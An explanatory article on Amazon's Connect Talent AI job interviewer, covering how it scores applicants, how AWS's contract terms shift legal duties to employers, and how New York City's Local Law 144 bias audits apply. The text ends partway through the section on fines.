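# Amazon Connect Talent and the Laws on Automated Hiring Interviews

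## What Amazon Connect Talent does in a job interview

Amazon Connect Talent is a program that interviews job applicants by voice, scores their answers and passes the scores to a recruiter. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, released a preview on April 28, 2026, and announced general availability in its September 21 news roundup. Such programs are called AI interviewers. They ask an applicant questions, adapt to the answers and score them, with no human interviewer in the conversation. AWS is the vendor, and the employer is the company that uses the program to fill its own jobs.

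AWS built the product for hiring large numbers of people. GeekWire says it is meant for manufacturing, logistics, retail and hospitality, which it contrasts with corporate recruiting. Recruiters in these industries often have more applications than one person can read, and applicants who wait too long for a reply take other jobs.

Lawmakers care about AI interviewers because one badly designed scoring method affects every applicant it scores. New York City, Illinois, Maryland, California, Colorado and the European Union all have rules relevant to these interviews, and under several of them an employer's duties depend partly on whether a person or the software makes the decision. AWS says a person always does. How much that person actually decides depends on how the product works and how the employer sets it up.

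### From job description to score

Suppose a retailer needs seasonal staff for its stores in New York, Chicago, Los Angeles, Denver and Paris, and a thousand people apply in each city. The retailer has the AI interview all of them, and a recruiter then looks only at the top-scoring fifth. One of the New York applicants is a woman who wants to work as a sales assistant.

Before the applicant hears about her interview, the recruiter gives the system an existing job description, and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) turn it into an interview plan. The plan lists the competencies that the job seems to require, such as problem-solving, with questions for each and criteria for judging the answers. Amazon says that recruiters review and approve this plan before the system contacts any candidate. According to AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs*, which date from the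 preview, recruiting managers can modify the competencies and questions before launch, and an employer can supply its own hiring principles to customize how the software evaluates people. AWS and the retailer therefore both shape the standard that the applicant has to meet, which complicates the question of who is responsible for it. AWS's contract terms address that question.

Once the recruiter approves the plan, the system automatically sends invitations. The applicant opens a web page with the retailer's branding on her phone, whenever suits her. She may have to complete a skills assessment as well as the interview. The AI also writes and scores the assessment, which covers areas such as logic, listening and her approach to work.

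Colleen Aubrey, the AWS senior vice president in charge of the product, told Reuters before the launch that candidates would know that AI was screening them, as CGTN (2026) reported. She added that the company was still working to make the voice sound natural and human. The more human the voice sounds, the more an applicant depends on an explicit notice. The FAQs do not specify what the notice contains or when the applicant receives it, and some state laws have specific requirements for both.

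The interview typically lasts 10 to 20 minutes. In a picture Amazon published with the announcement, the AI interviewer asks a candidate to describe a time when they went above and beyond for a customer. The next question depends on the reply. If the applicant in New York says only that she once stayed late to help someone, the software might ask what the customer needed and how it turned out. An applicant who had already explained this would get a different question. During the preview, the service worked in English, Portuguese, French, Italian, German and Spanish, so the retailer could interview its Paris applicants in French.

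The software then scores the interview. Releasebot's *Amazon Web Services Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which carries the text of AWS's September roundup, describes this step most specifically: the software scores each competency against a rubric (a written scale of what counts as a weak or a strong answer) and ties every score to specific evidence from the interview. For the question about the customer, the evidence would presumably be the passage where the applicant tells her story.

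By the next morning the recruiter has a brief on each candidate, with competency scores, a full transcript, notes and the software's reasons for its scores. According to the FAQs, recruiters can play back a recording of the interview. The results can also go into the employer's applicant tracking system, the database where most large employers keep applications.

The recruiter decides what score is good enough, as Pasquale DeMaio, the AWS vice president responsible for the product, explained in an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Connect's second act* (2026). Employers can adjust their thresholds as they learn how scores relate to retention or performance in their own jobs. The retailer's rule of looking at the top fifth is one such threshold. AWS does not prescribe this rule, and its description of the product does not rule it out.

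### AWS's claims and the evidence for them

On its product page, *Amazon Connect Talent*, AWS promises every candidate "consistent, objective evaluation" and an interview that reduces "human preconceptions". A recruiter may well judge the same answer differently when tired, and a program that applies one rubric to every applicant removes that source of luck. But AWS also calls its interviews structured, which in hiring research usually means that every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer marks the answers on a fixed scale. Adaptive questioning loosens the first requirement. Two applicants with equally thin opening answers could get follow-up questions that help one more than the other, and the program would then score that difference as a difference in skill, even with a consistent rubric.

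The reasons attached to each score help a recruiter review individual marks. A recruiter who sees a low mark for problem-solving beside the relevant passage can check that the applicant said those words and can disagree with the mark. It is much harder to check whether another applicant who said nearly the same thing received the same mark, because that requires comparing many interviews.

AWS has described the system's anonymity in two ways. At the April launch, Amazon wrote that the system removes names and identifying information from recruiters' dashboards, so that recruiters see scores and performance data but no résumés. This protects applicants from the recruiter's prejudices but doesn't affect how the software scores them. In the September text, AWS says that all candidate data is also anonymized during the AI's evaluation. It does not explain there what the software removes, or whether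 it scores the sound of the voice or only the words. SiliconANGLE listed accent among the sources of bias that the anonymized dashboard eliminates, but a recruiter who plays the recording still hears the accent and can usually guess the speaker's sex and rough age. The words alone can also reveal personal details, for instance when an applicant mentions a church group or a year of maternity leave. If the scores go back into an applicant tracking system that holds names and résumés, the recruiter can match them there.

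Legally, AWS's most important claim is that people make the decisions. AWS repeats it in nearly every description of the product, and in the September text it writes that recruiters keep "final decision authority over every hire". Taken literally, this covers only the people who are hired. In the retailer's New York store, the recruiter examines 200 candidates, so a person chooses everyone who gets a job. No person looks at the other 800, who are excluded because they scored below a cut-off that someone at the retailer chose.

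The time savings that AWS advertises give employers a reason to adopt something like the retailer's rule, though that rule may look careless. DeMaio told SiliconANGLE that hiring cycles can shrink from "a week or weeks" to a day. A thousand interviews of 10 to 20 minutes each produce about 170 to 330 hours of recordings. A recruiter would need one to two months of full-time work to listen to them all, roughly as long as conducting the interviews in person. Reading transcripts is faster, and reading only scores is faster still. An employer that wants an answer by the next day has to leave most of the material unread, whatever the dashboard makes available.

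AWS has published little that would let an outsider judge the scores. It writes that the assessments are "designed to predict candidate success", but the product page, FAQs and release notices contain no validation study, which would test whether people who score well in these interviews go on to do the job well or stay in it longer. They also contain no comparison of scores by sex or race, and nothing about what happens to an applicant who cannot take a spoken interview because of a disability. In its launch announcement, Amazon names companies that use the supply-chain and customer-service products released under the same brand, but none that uses Talent.

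In AWS's defense, no single study could settle the matter for every employer. The AI writes new questions from each job description and the employer then edits them, so the retailer could learn only a little about sales assistants in New York from a good result for warehouse staff in Ohio. DeMaio also acknowledged the product's limits. "You can never provably remove 100% of bias," he told SiliconANGLE, and he called hiring a "shared responsibility" between AWS and its customers. Still, a vendor can test a scoring method on several common jobs and publish the results, and AWS is well placed to do so because it belongs to one of the largest employers in the world. Experiments on other AI interviewers provide some of the missing evidence, but they concern different software.

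AWS's launch notice, *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026), lists the service as available from two groups of data centers, in Northern Virginia and Oregon. In the FAQs, AWS promised more regions according to demand, but the September roundup lists no new regions. Based on the published information, a French applicant to the Paris store could interview in French, but on a system that runs in the United States.

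### Where the product came from

Amazon hired about 250,000 seasonal workers for the 2025 holiday peak, and it presents Connect Talent as a way for other companies to buy that experience. In its FAQs, Amazon describes the product as "informed by" technology it uses to hire hundreds of thousands of people a year, a description that doesn't specify how much of the software is the same. Amazon does not state in any of the announcements that the voice interviewer interviewed those 250,000 people.

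Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in October 2018 on an earlier attempt by Amazon to automate hiring. In 2014, a team started building a program that rated résumés from one to five stars, which it trained on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. The program learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club. Engineers corrected for those terms but could not be sure that the program would not sort men from women in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company told Reuters that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

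Connect Talent works on spoken answers, and nothing in AWS's account ties it to the abandoned résumé program. But that program learned to prefer men from past applications, without anyone telling it to, and applied the preference through words that correlated with being a woman. Taking the name off a transcript does not remove those words.

AWS also entered this market late. In TechTarget's *Amazon Connect Talent*, the independent analyst Josh Bersin called the market mature and crowded, and wondered whether it was worth Amazon's time, since HR departments all want to customize the software for their own companies. McDonald's already screens applicants with bots from Paradox, and Starbucks with one from Sapia.ai. Hirevue (2026), another established supplier of hiring software, launched a voice-based AI interviewer on June 18, seven weeks after the AWS preview. Most of the legal questions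 about Connect Talent therefore apply to its competitors too, and some of the relevant lawsuits and experiments concern their products.

### How the law measures discrimination

American law distinguishes two forms of discrimination in hiring. Disparate treatment means that an employer treats an applicant worse because of sex, race or another protected characteristic. For example, a recruiter might skip applicants with foreign-sounding names, which is harder to do when the names are hidden. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group and the needs of the job do not justify it, whatever the employer intended. For example, a minimum height for shop staff would exclude far more women than men, so its legality would depend on whether the work requires tall people. European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.

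An AI interviewer is more likely to raise the second problem than the first, because it scores everybody by the same method, and that method may suit some groups better than others. One can check for this effect by comparing the groups' selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants who move forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

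Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply to the retailer's New York store, and that the top-scoring fifth consists of 120 men and 80 women. The selection rate is 24 percent for men (120/500) and 16 percent for women (80/500), so the impact ratio for women is 16/24, or about 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact, so this result would call for an explanation.

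The rule is only a first check. With a few dozen applicants, the results of two or three people can move the ratio across 0.8 by chance, and with many thousands, a ratio above 0.8 can still reflect a real disadvantage. A low ratio also doesn't settle whether the interview is justified. The retailer could answer that the interview picks out people who sell better, but it would want a validation study to support that claim, and AWS has not published one.

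The ratio depends on the cut-off as well as on the software. Suppose the recruiter looked at the top half of the same ranking, which held 270 men and 230 women. The rates would be 54 and 46 percent and the ratio about 0.85, on the safe side of the line, although no applicant's score had changed. Because the employer sets the cut-off, AWS could not state the ratio in advance, and the retailer would have to count to find out.

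A recruiter's final decision does not necessarily correct an imbalance created by the scores. If the recruiter hires a quarter of the 200 people on the shortlist and treats men and women alike, the store hires 30 men and 20 women. That is 6 percent of the men who applied and 4 percent of the women, so the impact ratio is still 0.67. To even out the result, the recruiter would have to hire women from the shortlist at one and a half times the rate of men, which would be disparate treatment if done on account of their sex. The recruiter, who does not see names or résumés, may not even notice the imbalance. To detect it, someone would have to collect data on the sex of all thousand applicants, including the 800 whom nobody looked at, and compare it with the scores.

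## What Amazon's contract leaves to the employer

AWS's contract leaves that counting to the retailer, along with nearly every other legal duty that the interview creates. AWS publishes the contract online as several documents. A company accepts the main one, the AWS Customer Agreement, by clicking a button or by using a service, unless it has negotiated its own agreement. The AWS Service Terms add rules for individual products, including ten clauses on Connect Talent (AWS, 2026), and override the Customer Agreement where the two conflict. The applicant is not a party to any of these documents.

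The ten clauses formed section 109 in the version of May 11, 2026. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online terms, AWS moved them to section 40 on May 28 without changing the wording. ConductAtlas' *Connect Talent bias monitoring obligation* reports that the clause on bias was still there on October 2, after the preview had ended. AWS has since issued a version dated October 13. The retailer can't rely on the wording staying the same, because AWS may change its terms by posting a new version, which binds every customer that keeps using the service. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) counts 13 material changes to the Service Terms in the 115 days up to September 2, though the terms cover all of AWS's products and many of the changes don't concern hiring.

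### Reviewing the scores

In clause 7, AWS writes that Connect Talent is "not intended to serve as the sole basis for employment decisions", which only describes what the product is for. The clause also imposes a duty on the employer, which is responsible for those decisions and for "reviewing all Amazon Connect Talent output data" before using the data to make one.

The retailer's plan probably breaches it, because the retailer would reject 800 of the thousand New York applicants on their scores alone. Rejecting someone is an employment decision, as hiring is, so on the natural reading the retailer has to review the output for all thousand. At five minutes a brief, that takes about 83 hours, or two weeks of full-time work, for one of the five cities. AWS does not define "reviewing", and the retailer could argue that a glance down the ranked list is enough. But "all output data" seems to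 include the transcript and the reasons for each score, which a recruiter who looks only at the scores has not reviewed.

A second document, AWS's Responsible AI Policy (2025), requires customers who use its AI for "consequential decisions", including hiring, to evaluate the risks and put appropriate human oversight and testing in place. The retailer must also explain how it complies if AWS asks, but AWS does not commit to asking. Neither document sets minimum standards for the review, such as how long it should take or whether the reviewer must be free to overrule a score. AWS markets human control to employers as a benefit, but under the contract it is the reason the employer is responsible for the result.

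### Notices, consents and Amazon's use of the interviews

Under clause 3, the retailer has to give applicants legally adequate privacy notices and obtain any consent the law requires. By accepting the terms, it also declares to AWS that it has already done so.

Clause 4 adds terms on wiretapping. Wiretap laws restrict recording a conversation or listening in on it without consent, and an AI interviewer records every conversation it holds. Under AWS's *Electronic Communication Notice and Consent Terms* (2026), the customer must tell everyone in the conversation that software may record, transcribe or otherwise process it, and must obtain any consent the law requires. The customer must do this on AWS's behalf as well as its own, and identify AWS as its service provider. If the consent named only the customer, someone might claim that AWS had listened in as an outsider. AWS can ask for proof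 of the consents, and the customer must cover AWS's losses if it fails to obtain them properly.

In the version dated March 16, 2026, six weeks before the launch, these wiretap terms are worded to apply only to Amazon Connect Health, and the sample notices AWS links to are for medical settings. The Talent clauses still refer employers to these terms. A careful retailer would follow them anyway, but it would have to write its own notice for job applicants.

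The notice also has to cover what Amazon does with the interviews. Under clause 2, AWS may by default store the content that Connect Talent processes and use it to improve the product and its underlying technologies. It may also use content that is not personal data to improve the AI of AWS and its affiliates. For both purposes, it may store the content outside the region where the employer runs the service. AWS makes a general promise in the Customer Agreement to use customers' content only as needed to provide the service or comply with the law, but the Service Terms override it.

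AWS treats patients' data more cautiously. For Connect Health, it limits product improvement to content from which it has removed details that identify the patient. It may use identifiable content for troubleshooting and testing, but not for training models. The Talent clauses contain neither limit, so AWS may presumably train the interviewer on a recording in which the applicant in New York gives her name and describes her last job.

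The retailer can stop this by setting an opt-out policy in AWS Organizations, the tool companies use to manage their AWS accounts. The applicant cannot opt out herself. Whoever controls the retailer's cloud accounts has to set the policy, and that is unlikely to be the recruiter. If nobody sets it, the retailer's notice also needs to explain Amazon's use of the interviews. If an applicant has a legal right to have her interview deleted, the retailer must pass her request on to AWS for any copy AWS has stored.

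### Disability, appeals and bias

Under clause 8, the retailer must comply with laws on employment, discrimination, disability accommodation, privacy, AI, wiretapping, recordkeeping and biometrics when it sets up the interview. The retailer is "solely responsible" for determining whether the product meets its legal obligations.

The retailer has the facts it needs to apply some of these laws. It can work out that a deaf applicant, or one with a severe stammer, needs another way to apply, although AWS does not commit to supplying one. Biometrics law may apply if the software extracts a voiceprint, a mathematical description of a voice that can identify the speaker. The retailer cannot see whether the software does that. AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms* (2024) cover its voice-identification service and several other products, but they predate Connect Talent, and the Talent clauses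 do not refer to them. This may suggest that AWS does not think it collects voiceprints from applicants, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether biometrics law applies, and the retailer has to make that decision alone.

Under clause 9, the retailer must, where the law requires it, tell applicants what role the software played, correct inaccurate data and hear appeals. If an applicant says she stayed late to help a customer, and the software transcribes this as "came late" and marks her down, the recruiter can play the recording and disregard the score. But AWS does not promise that the retailer can have the interview scored again from a corrected transcript, so her place in the ranking might not change unless someone moves her by hand.

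Clause 10 requires the retailer to use the product in a way that limits bias and disparate impact, watch the output for signs of either, and correct what it finds. The retailer must also keep records of any bias audits or impact assessments that the law requires. To correct bias, it can rewrite questions, drop a competency or lower the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from the top fifth to the top half, which lifted the women's impact ratio above 0.8 in the earlier example, would also raise the number of briefs the recruiter receives from 200 to 500. The retailer cannot change how the model scores an answer, and clause 6 bars it from trying to extract the model or reproduce its training data.

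The employer may still test the results. AWS lets customers run "benchmarks" of its services if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test. AWS probably wrote this rule for comparisons of speed and cost. If it also covers bias audits, an employer that publishes its audit would have to publish the interviews too, which privacy law would probably not allow.

### Corey Quinn's objection

Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills and writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, criticized the product at its launch in a post quoted in jmason.ie's *Amazon Connect Talent vs. bias law*. He wrote that the product is an automated employment decision tool under New York City's rules, so it needs a yearly independent bias audit with public results, and candidates must get at least ten business days' notice. The launch materials, he said, "mention none of this". He took AWS's position to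 be that hiding names from recruiters solves the problem of bias, and he disagreed because other information stands in for race or sex, such as speech patterns, zip codes, schooling or the résumé already in the employer's database. He did not think the product was bad, but he thought AWS should have told customers what they need to do before they use it in New York.

Quinn is right about the launch materials. The launch notice, product page and FAQs don't mention a bias audit. AWS does offer "complete audit trails" in the FAQs, and it writes on the product page that the reasons given for each recommendation can help an employer comply with hiring requirements. But an audit trail records what the software did with each applicant, while a bias audit compares groups of applicants. The trails for a thousand applicants could each look reasonable even if the impact ratio between two groups was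 0.67.

His point about stand-ins is also sound, and speech patterns are his most relevant example for a voice interview. A bias audit is useful here because it measures results, so the auditor can find that the women's scores are lower without knowing which wording lowered them. Whether New York's law covers the retailer is less certain than Quinn made it sound, because it depends on how the retailer uses the scores.

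Clause 10 is the closest AWS comes to an answer. It shows that AWS knows its customers may need bias audits, and AWS does not claim there that anonymity is enough. AWS writes that its own efforts against bias "do not relieve" the employer of its independent duty to prevent, assess and address it. This answers the charge that AWS considers bias solved, but not Quinn's main complaint about missing guidance. In a document that ConductAtlas counted at 996 sentences, AWS tells employers to understand their obligations but names no hiring law.

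There is a case for AWS's approach, since the result depends partly on the employer's own questions and cut-off, and the employer can more easily learn its applicants' sex and race. Other vendors have nonetheless taken on part of the work. Greenhouse, a hiring-software company, reports in *Talent Matching, bias audits and transparency* that it hired an outside firm, Warden AI, to test its matching algorithms continuously for differences between demographic groups.

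### What the retailer would need from AWS

To carry out these duties well, the retailer would first want AWS's test results. Before its first interview it has no scores to analyze, so only AWS or another employer could tell it how men and women tend to score. In clause 10, AWS mentions its efforts to reduce bias but does not describe them, promise to continue them or offer to share the results.

The retailer would also need to know when the scoring changes. If it audits the interviewer in October and AWS replaces the underlying model in November, the audit describes software that is no longer in use, and a score of 70 may no longer mean what it did. The Customer Agreement (AWS, 2026) lets AWS change its services. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function, but replacing the scoring model wouldn't discontinue one. The closest promise is in the Service Terms,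 where AWS agrees to make reasonable efforts to announce scheduled maintenance, including upgrades. It does not agree to explain how an upgrade affects the scores.

Finally, the retailer would want to compare its own score distribution with those of other employers. If women score lower in similar interviews at every employer, the software is the likely cause, but if they score lower only at the retailer, the likely cause is its own questions. But the retailer sees only its own applicants. AWS may learn from the interviews of every employer that has not opted out, but it does not agree to report anything back.

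A large customer might get some of this by asking, or by negotiating its own contract. It should have any assurance written into that contract, because the standard agreement supersedes all other representations, written or verbal, and AWS supplies its services "as is". A sales representative's statement that the scores are fair would therefore give the employer little protection.

Employers that used the preview had even less to rely on. AWS advises customers not to process sensitive data in previews unless it tells them otherwise, but in the Talent FAQs it invited them to start evaluating candidates. It also warned that content from a preview might not carry over to the finished product, a risk for any employer that has to keep hiring records. AWS capped its liability for a preview at the amount the customer had paid for it, and the Talent preview was free.

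### What the contract can change for an applicant

Suppose the applicant in New York and other women sue both companies over the ratio of 0.67. Under the Customer Agreement, the retailer must defend AWS and cover its losses from claims about the retailer's use of the service, as far as the law permits. AWS makes a matching promise only for claims that its services infringe someone's intellectual property. The retailer would therefore pay its own lawyers, AWS's lawyers and any damages against AWS. If it then tried to recover its losses from AWS, arguing that the scoring was faulty, it could get back at most what it had paid for the service in the preceding 12 months. The same cap applies to the retailer's liability to AWS, but not to its duty to indemnify AWS. Colorado limits indemnity clauses of this kind.

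All of this settles which company bears the cost. It does not reduce what the women can claim, because their rights come from statutes and they never agreed to AWS's terms. The companies' contract also cannot determine whether the women may sue AWS directly, a question now before the American courts, or remove the duties that the EU AI Act places on vendors.

The contract could still help an applicant indirectly. A retailer that follows clause 7 will have someone read her transcript, and AWS could suspend a customer that ignores its terms. In a lawsuit, her lawyers might point out that AWS had told the retailer to review every result and watch for bias. But she would have trouble enforcing clause 7 herself. If the recruiter never opens her brief, the retailer has broken a promise to AWS, but whether it has also broken the law depends on where she applied.

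## New York City: the bias audit under Local Law 144

Under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), an employer may not screen applicants with an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants who live in the city. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the rules for applying the law and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. Whether the retailer must meet these requirements for its New York store depends on how its recruiter uses the interview scores.

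### When a score brings an employer under the law

The law defines an AEDT as a process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation. A tool counts only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Connect Talent's scores are simplified outputs, but its transcripts are not, because the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) excludes the output of tools that merely transcribe an interview. An employer that let the software conduct the interviews and read only the transcripts would need no audit.

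Under the rule, a computer must also help choose what the tool looks at and how much each element counts. Here, the AI proposes the competencies and then determines which parts of an answer deserve credit. The retailer might argue that its recruiter chose the competencies by approving the interview plan, but that argument looks weak given the AI's role.

A tool meets the "substantially assist or replace" test if it satisfies any one of the three conditions in the department's rule.

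An employer meets this test by relying on the score alone. The retailer does this with the 800 New York applicants below its cut-off, since nobody considers anything else about them. The law covers screening as well as hiring, so AWS's assurance that recruiters have the final say over every hire makes no difference. In one of the department's examples, an employer uses a tool only to screen résumés at an early stage and still needs an audit.

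An employer also meets the test if it considers several criteria but gives the score more weight than any other criterion. Suppose the retailer ranked applicants by a total in which the interview counted for 50 percent, shop experience for 30 and weekend availability for 20. The interview score would outweigh each of the others, so the retailer would need an audit even if a person calculated every total by hand.

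The last way is to let the score overrule a conclusion that someone reached on other grounds. This happens if a store manager meets the applicant and puts her on the shortlist, but the retailer then removes her because she scored below 60.

The same score would fall outside the law if the retailer gave the interview, experience and availability a third of the weight each. The score would then not be the only factor or outweigh another, and the retailer would not use it to overrule anybody. The retailer would not need an audit or owe the applicant a notice, even though the software, questions and marks would be the same and a low mark could still keep her off the shortlist.

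Connect Talent makes such arrangements easier to defend because it scores each competency separately. An employer could weight five competency scores at 15 percent each and experience at 25 percent, and then argue that no single score outweighs experience, even though the software's scores make up 75 percent of the total. The rule does not settle whether several scores from one tool count together.

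Corey Quinn's claim that the product is an AEDT is therefore right for an employer like the retailer, but whether a product is an AEDT depends on how it is used. Clause 7 of AWS's terms requires the retailer to review the output for all thousand applicants. If it did, it would no longer rely on the score alone, but it would still need an audit if the score counted more than any other criterion. The law goes by the weights the employer sets, and experiments on how recruiters treat AI scores bear on whether a score assigned a third of the weight actually gets a third in their decisions.

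The job must also be in the city. In its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection describes this as a job at an office in New York at least part of the time. The law itself is not limited to offices, so a job in a shop presumably counts.

### What the retailer owes its applicants

The retailer needs an auditor who was not involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. The auditor cannot work for the retailer or AWS, or have a material financial interest in either. AWS may arrange an audit for its customers, but the employer alone is responsible for it, according to the department's FAQs.

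Before the first interview, the retailer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. It also includes the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know. The retailer must add the date it began using the tool and keep all this online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

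In the notice, the employer must tell applicants that it will use an AEDT, which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, and how to request an alternative process or a disability accommodation. The department's rule does not require the employer to provide an alternative process, so DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates the requirement when it calls this a right to opt out. The employer can refuse an applicant who simply dislikes talking to software, though disability law may give an applicant with a severe stammer a right to an alternative.

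The employer must give the notice at least ten business days before it uses the tool. If the retailer emails the notice after someone applies, it must then wait ten business days before interviewing that applicant with the tool. The retailer may instead post one general notice on its jobs page, wait ten business days once, and then interview people for any job on the day they apply. That option suits an employer that bought an AI interviewer for its speed. The retailer has to notify only city residents, so an applicant who commutes from New Jersey has no right to the notice.

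Applicants can also find out what type of data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it. The employer either puts this on its website or answers a written request within 30 days.

### Auditing a tool that has just come out

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning results from real applicants. Employers that use the same tool may pool their results, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any other data. The summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from. The department sets no standard for test data and leaves the auditor to judge how much historical data is enough.

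This gives the retailer two options for its first season. It could rely on an audit that pools the results of employers that have already used Connect Talent, including during the preview, without contributing any data. It could also rely on an audit that uses test data, for example from mock interviews with paid volunteers who state their sex and race. Either option needs help from AWS or from other customers.

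An audit from October 2026 expires in October 2027, and by then the retailer will have interviewed a thousand people in New York alone. If that is enough data for a statistically significant audit, the retailer can no longer use test data. It can still use a pooled audit, but only if it gives the auditor its own results.

To get usable results, the employer must also ask applicants for their sex and race. The department bars auditors from guessing these from names or with software. But it suggests that employers that do not collect this information use test data. An employer that never asks may therefore be able to rely on test data every year, which gives it a reason not to ask.

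An audit that uses test data can be almost worthless. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 published reports, and 16 percent of the reports used test data. One set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Some auditors had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, which would make an AI interviewer look fair however it treated real applicants' voices.

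Pooled data from real applicants can hide what happens in a particular job. Suppose 60 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants score above the median for sales jobs, and the figures are reversed for warehouse jobs. If each group has as many applicants for sales jobs as for warehouse jobs, the pooled rate is 45 percent for both groups and the impact ratio is 1.00. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticizes the city's guidance because the department's worked example seems to merge all the data across positions and employers. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit on its website.

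The rule also sets no separate deadline for a new audit when a vendor replaces the model that produces the scores. If AWS replaced the model in November, the retailer could arguably keep relying on its October audit for another eleven months. The published summaries might not reveal the change. Gerchick and colleagues had trouble comparing the 2023 and 2024 audits of the same tools, partly because the reports gave no version numbers.

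### How a sound audit can go with a lopsided shortlist

Under the rule, the auditor of a tool that selects applicants compares selection rates, as in the earlier example of men and women at the New York store. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor compares scoring rates, meaning the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor makes separate comparisons by sex, by race, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

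The same thousand New York applicants can also be grouped by race. For simplicity, this example assumes three groups, and all the figures are invented.

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio (scoring) | In the top 200 | Selection rate | Impact ratio (selection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 500 | 260 | 52% | 1.00 | 130 | 26% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 300 | 150 | 50% | 0.96 | 46 | 15.3% | 0.59 |
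| Black | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.87 | 24 | 12% | 0.46 |

The recruiter sees only the top 200 applicants, and a Black applicant is less than half as likely as a white applicant to be among them. The interview still looks sound when judged by scoring rates, because every ratio is well above 0.8.

Both sets of ratios come from the same thousand scores. The scoring rate depends only on whether each applicant scores above the median, so an applicant just above it counts as much as the top scorer. Only the top 200 applicants make the shortlist. Half of the white applicants above the median make it (130 of 260), compared with 31 percent of the Hispanic applicants (46 of 150) and 27 percent of the Black applicants (24 of 90).

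Some of this gap would appear even if nothing were odd in the scoring. If two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and one curve sits slightly lower, the ratio of the shares above the cut-off falls as the cut-off rises. Curves that put 52 percent of white and 45 percent of Black applicants above the median would put 26 percent and about 21 percent above the retailer's cut-off, lowering the ratio from 0.87 to 0.79. A drop to 0.46 requires another difference near the top of the scale. The rubric might, for instance, give its highest marks only for a style of storytelling that is more common among white applicants. An audit at the median would miss both effects.

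It is unclear which calculation the retailer has to publish. Connect Talent scores people and the retailer selects them with a cut-off, so an auditor could reasonably report only the scoring rates. But the tool arguably selects people too, because the retailer advances the tool's 200 top scorers without looking at anyone else. The rule's calculations are a minimum, and a careful employer would ask for both calculations. Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic threshold, since employers set many different ones, and recommend that auditors measure disparities at every point in the range of scores.

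Local Law 144 requires an audit but no particular result, so the retailer could keep using the tool even with the worse figures. In another of the department's worked examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Under this law, the employer could publish that number and keep using the scores. Federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the published ratio as evidence in a lawsuit.

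### What the audit leaves out

The law requires comparisons only by sex, race and ethnicity, so the audit can leave out age, disability, pregnancy and religion, some of which matter a great deal in a spoken interview. If the software marks down people who pause often or speak indistinctly, applicants who stammer or have had a stroke would score badly, and the audit would not detect it. The audit also misses accent, except where accent correlates with race. A recent immigrant from Lagos and a Black applicant who grew up in Brooklyn belong to the same category, so good scores for one could offset bad scores for the other.

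An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which among a thousand applicants means groups of fewer than 20. In such small groups, one person's result can change the ratio considerably. In the department's résumé example, 7 of 17 Native American women move forward, for an impact ratio of 0.79. If one more had moved forward, the ratio would have been 0.90. But the exclusion mostly removes the same groups from every audit, and Gerchick and colleagues found that Native American and Pacific Islander applicants often had no reported ratio.

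The audit's ratios also leave out applicants who don't state their race or sex, though the auditor must report how many there are. Gerchick and colleagues found such applicants in 83 percent of the audits they examined, and in several audits they outnumbered the applicants who did state both.

They worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the applicants who did not state their group belonged to a single one. If *a* people from a group applied, *s* of them succeeded and *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). The low end assumes that all *x* applicants failed, and the high end assumes that they all succeeded. Suppose another 100 people had applied to the New York store without stating their race. The scoring rate for Black applicants could then be anywhere from 30 percent (90/300) to 63 percent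 (190/300). With the white rate held at 52 percent, the impact ratio could range from 0.58 to 1.22, compared with 0.87 in the published audit.

On this assumption, 70 percent of the impact ratios in audits that disclosed the missing numbers could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues admit the missing people probably don't all come from one group. When they spread them across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 percent.

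### Fines and the case for keeping quiet

The law sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones. The *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* in the Rules of the City of New York sets the usual fines at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. If the retailer used the tool for 30 days without an audit, it would owe $11,250 if the city treated every day as a first violation, or $43,725 if the city treated the later days as repeat violations.

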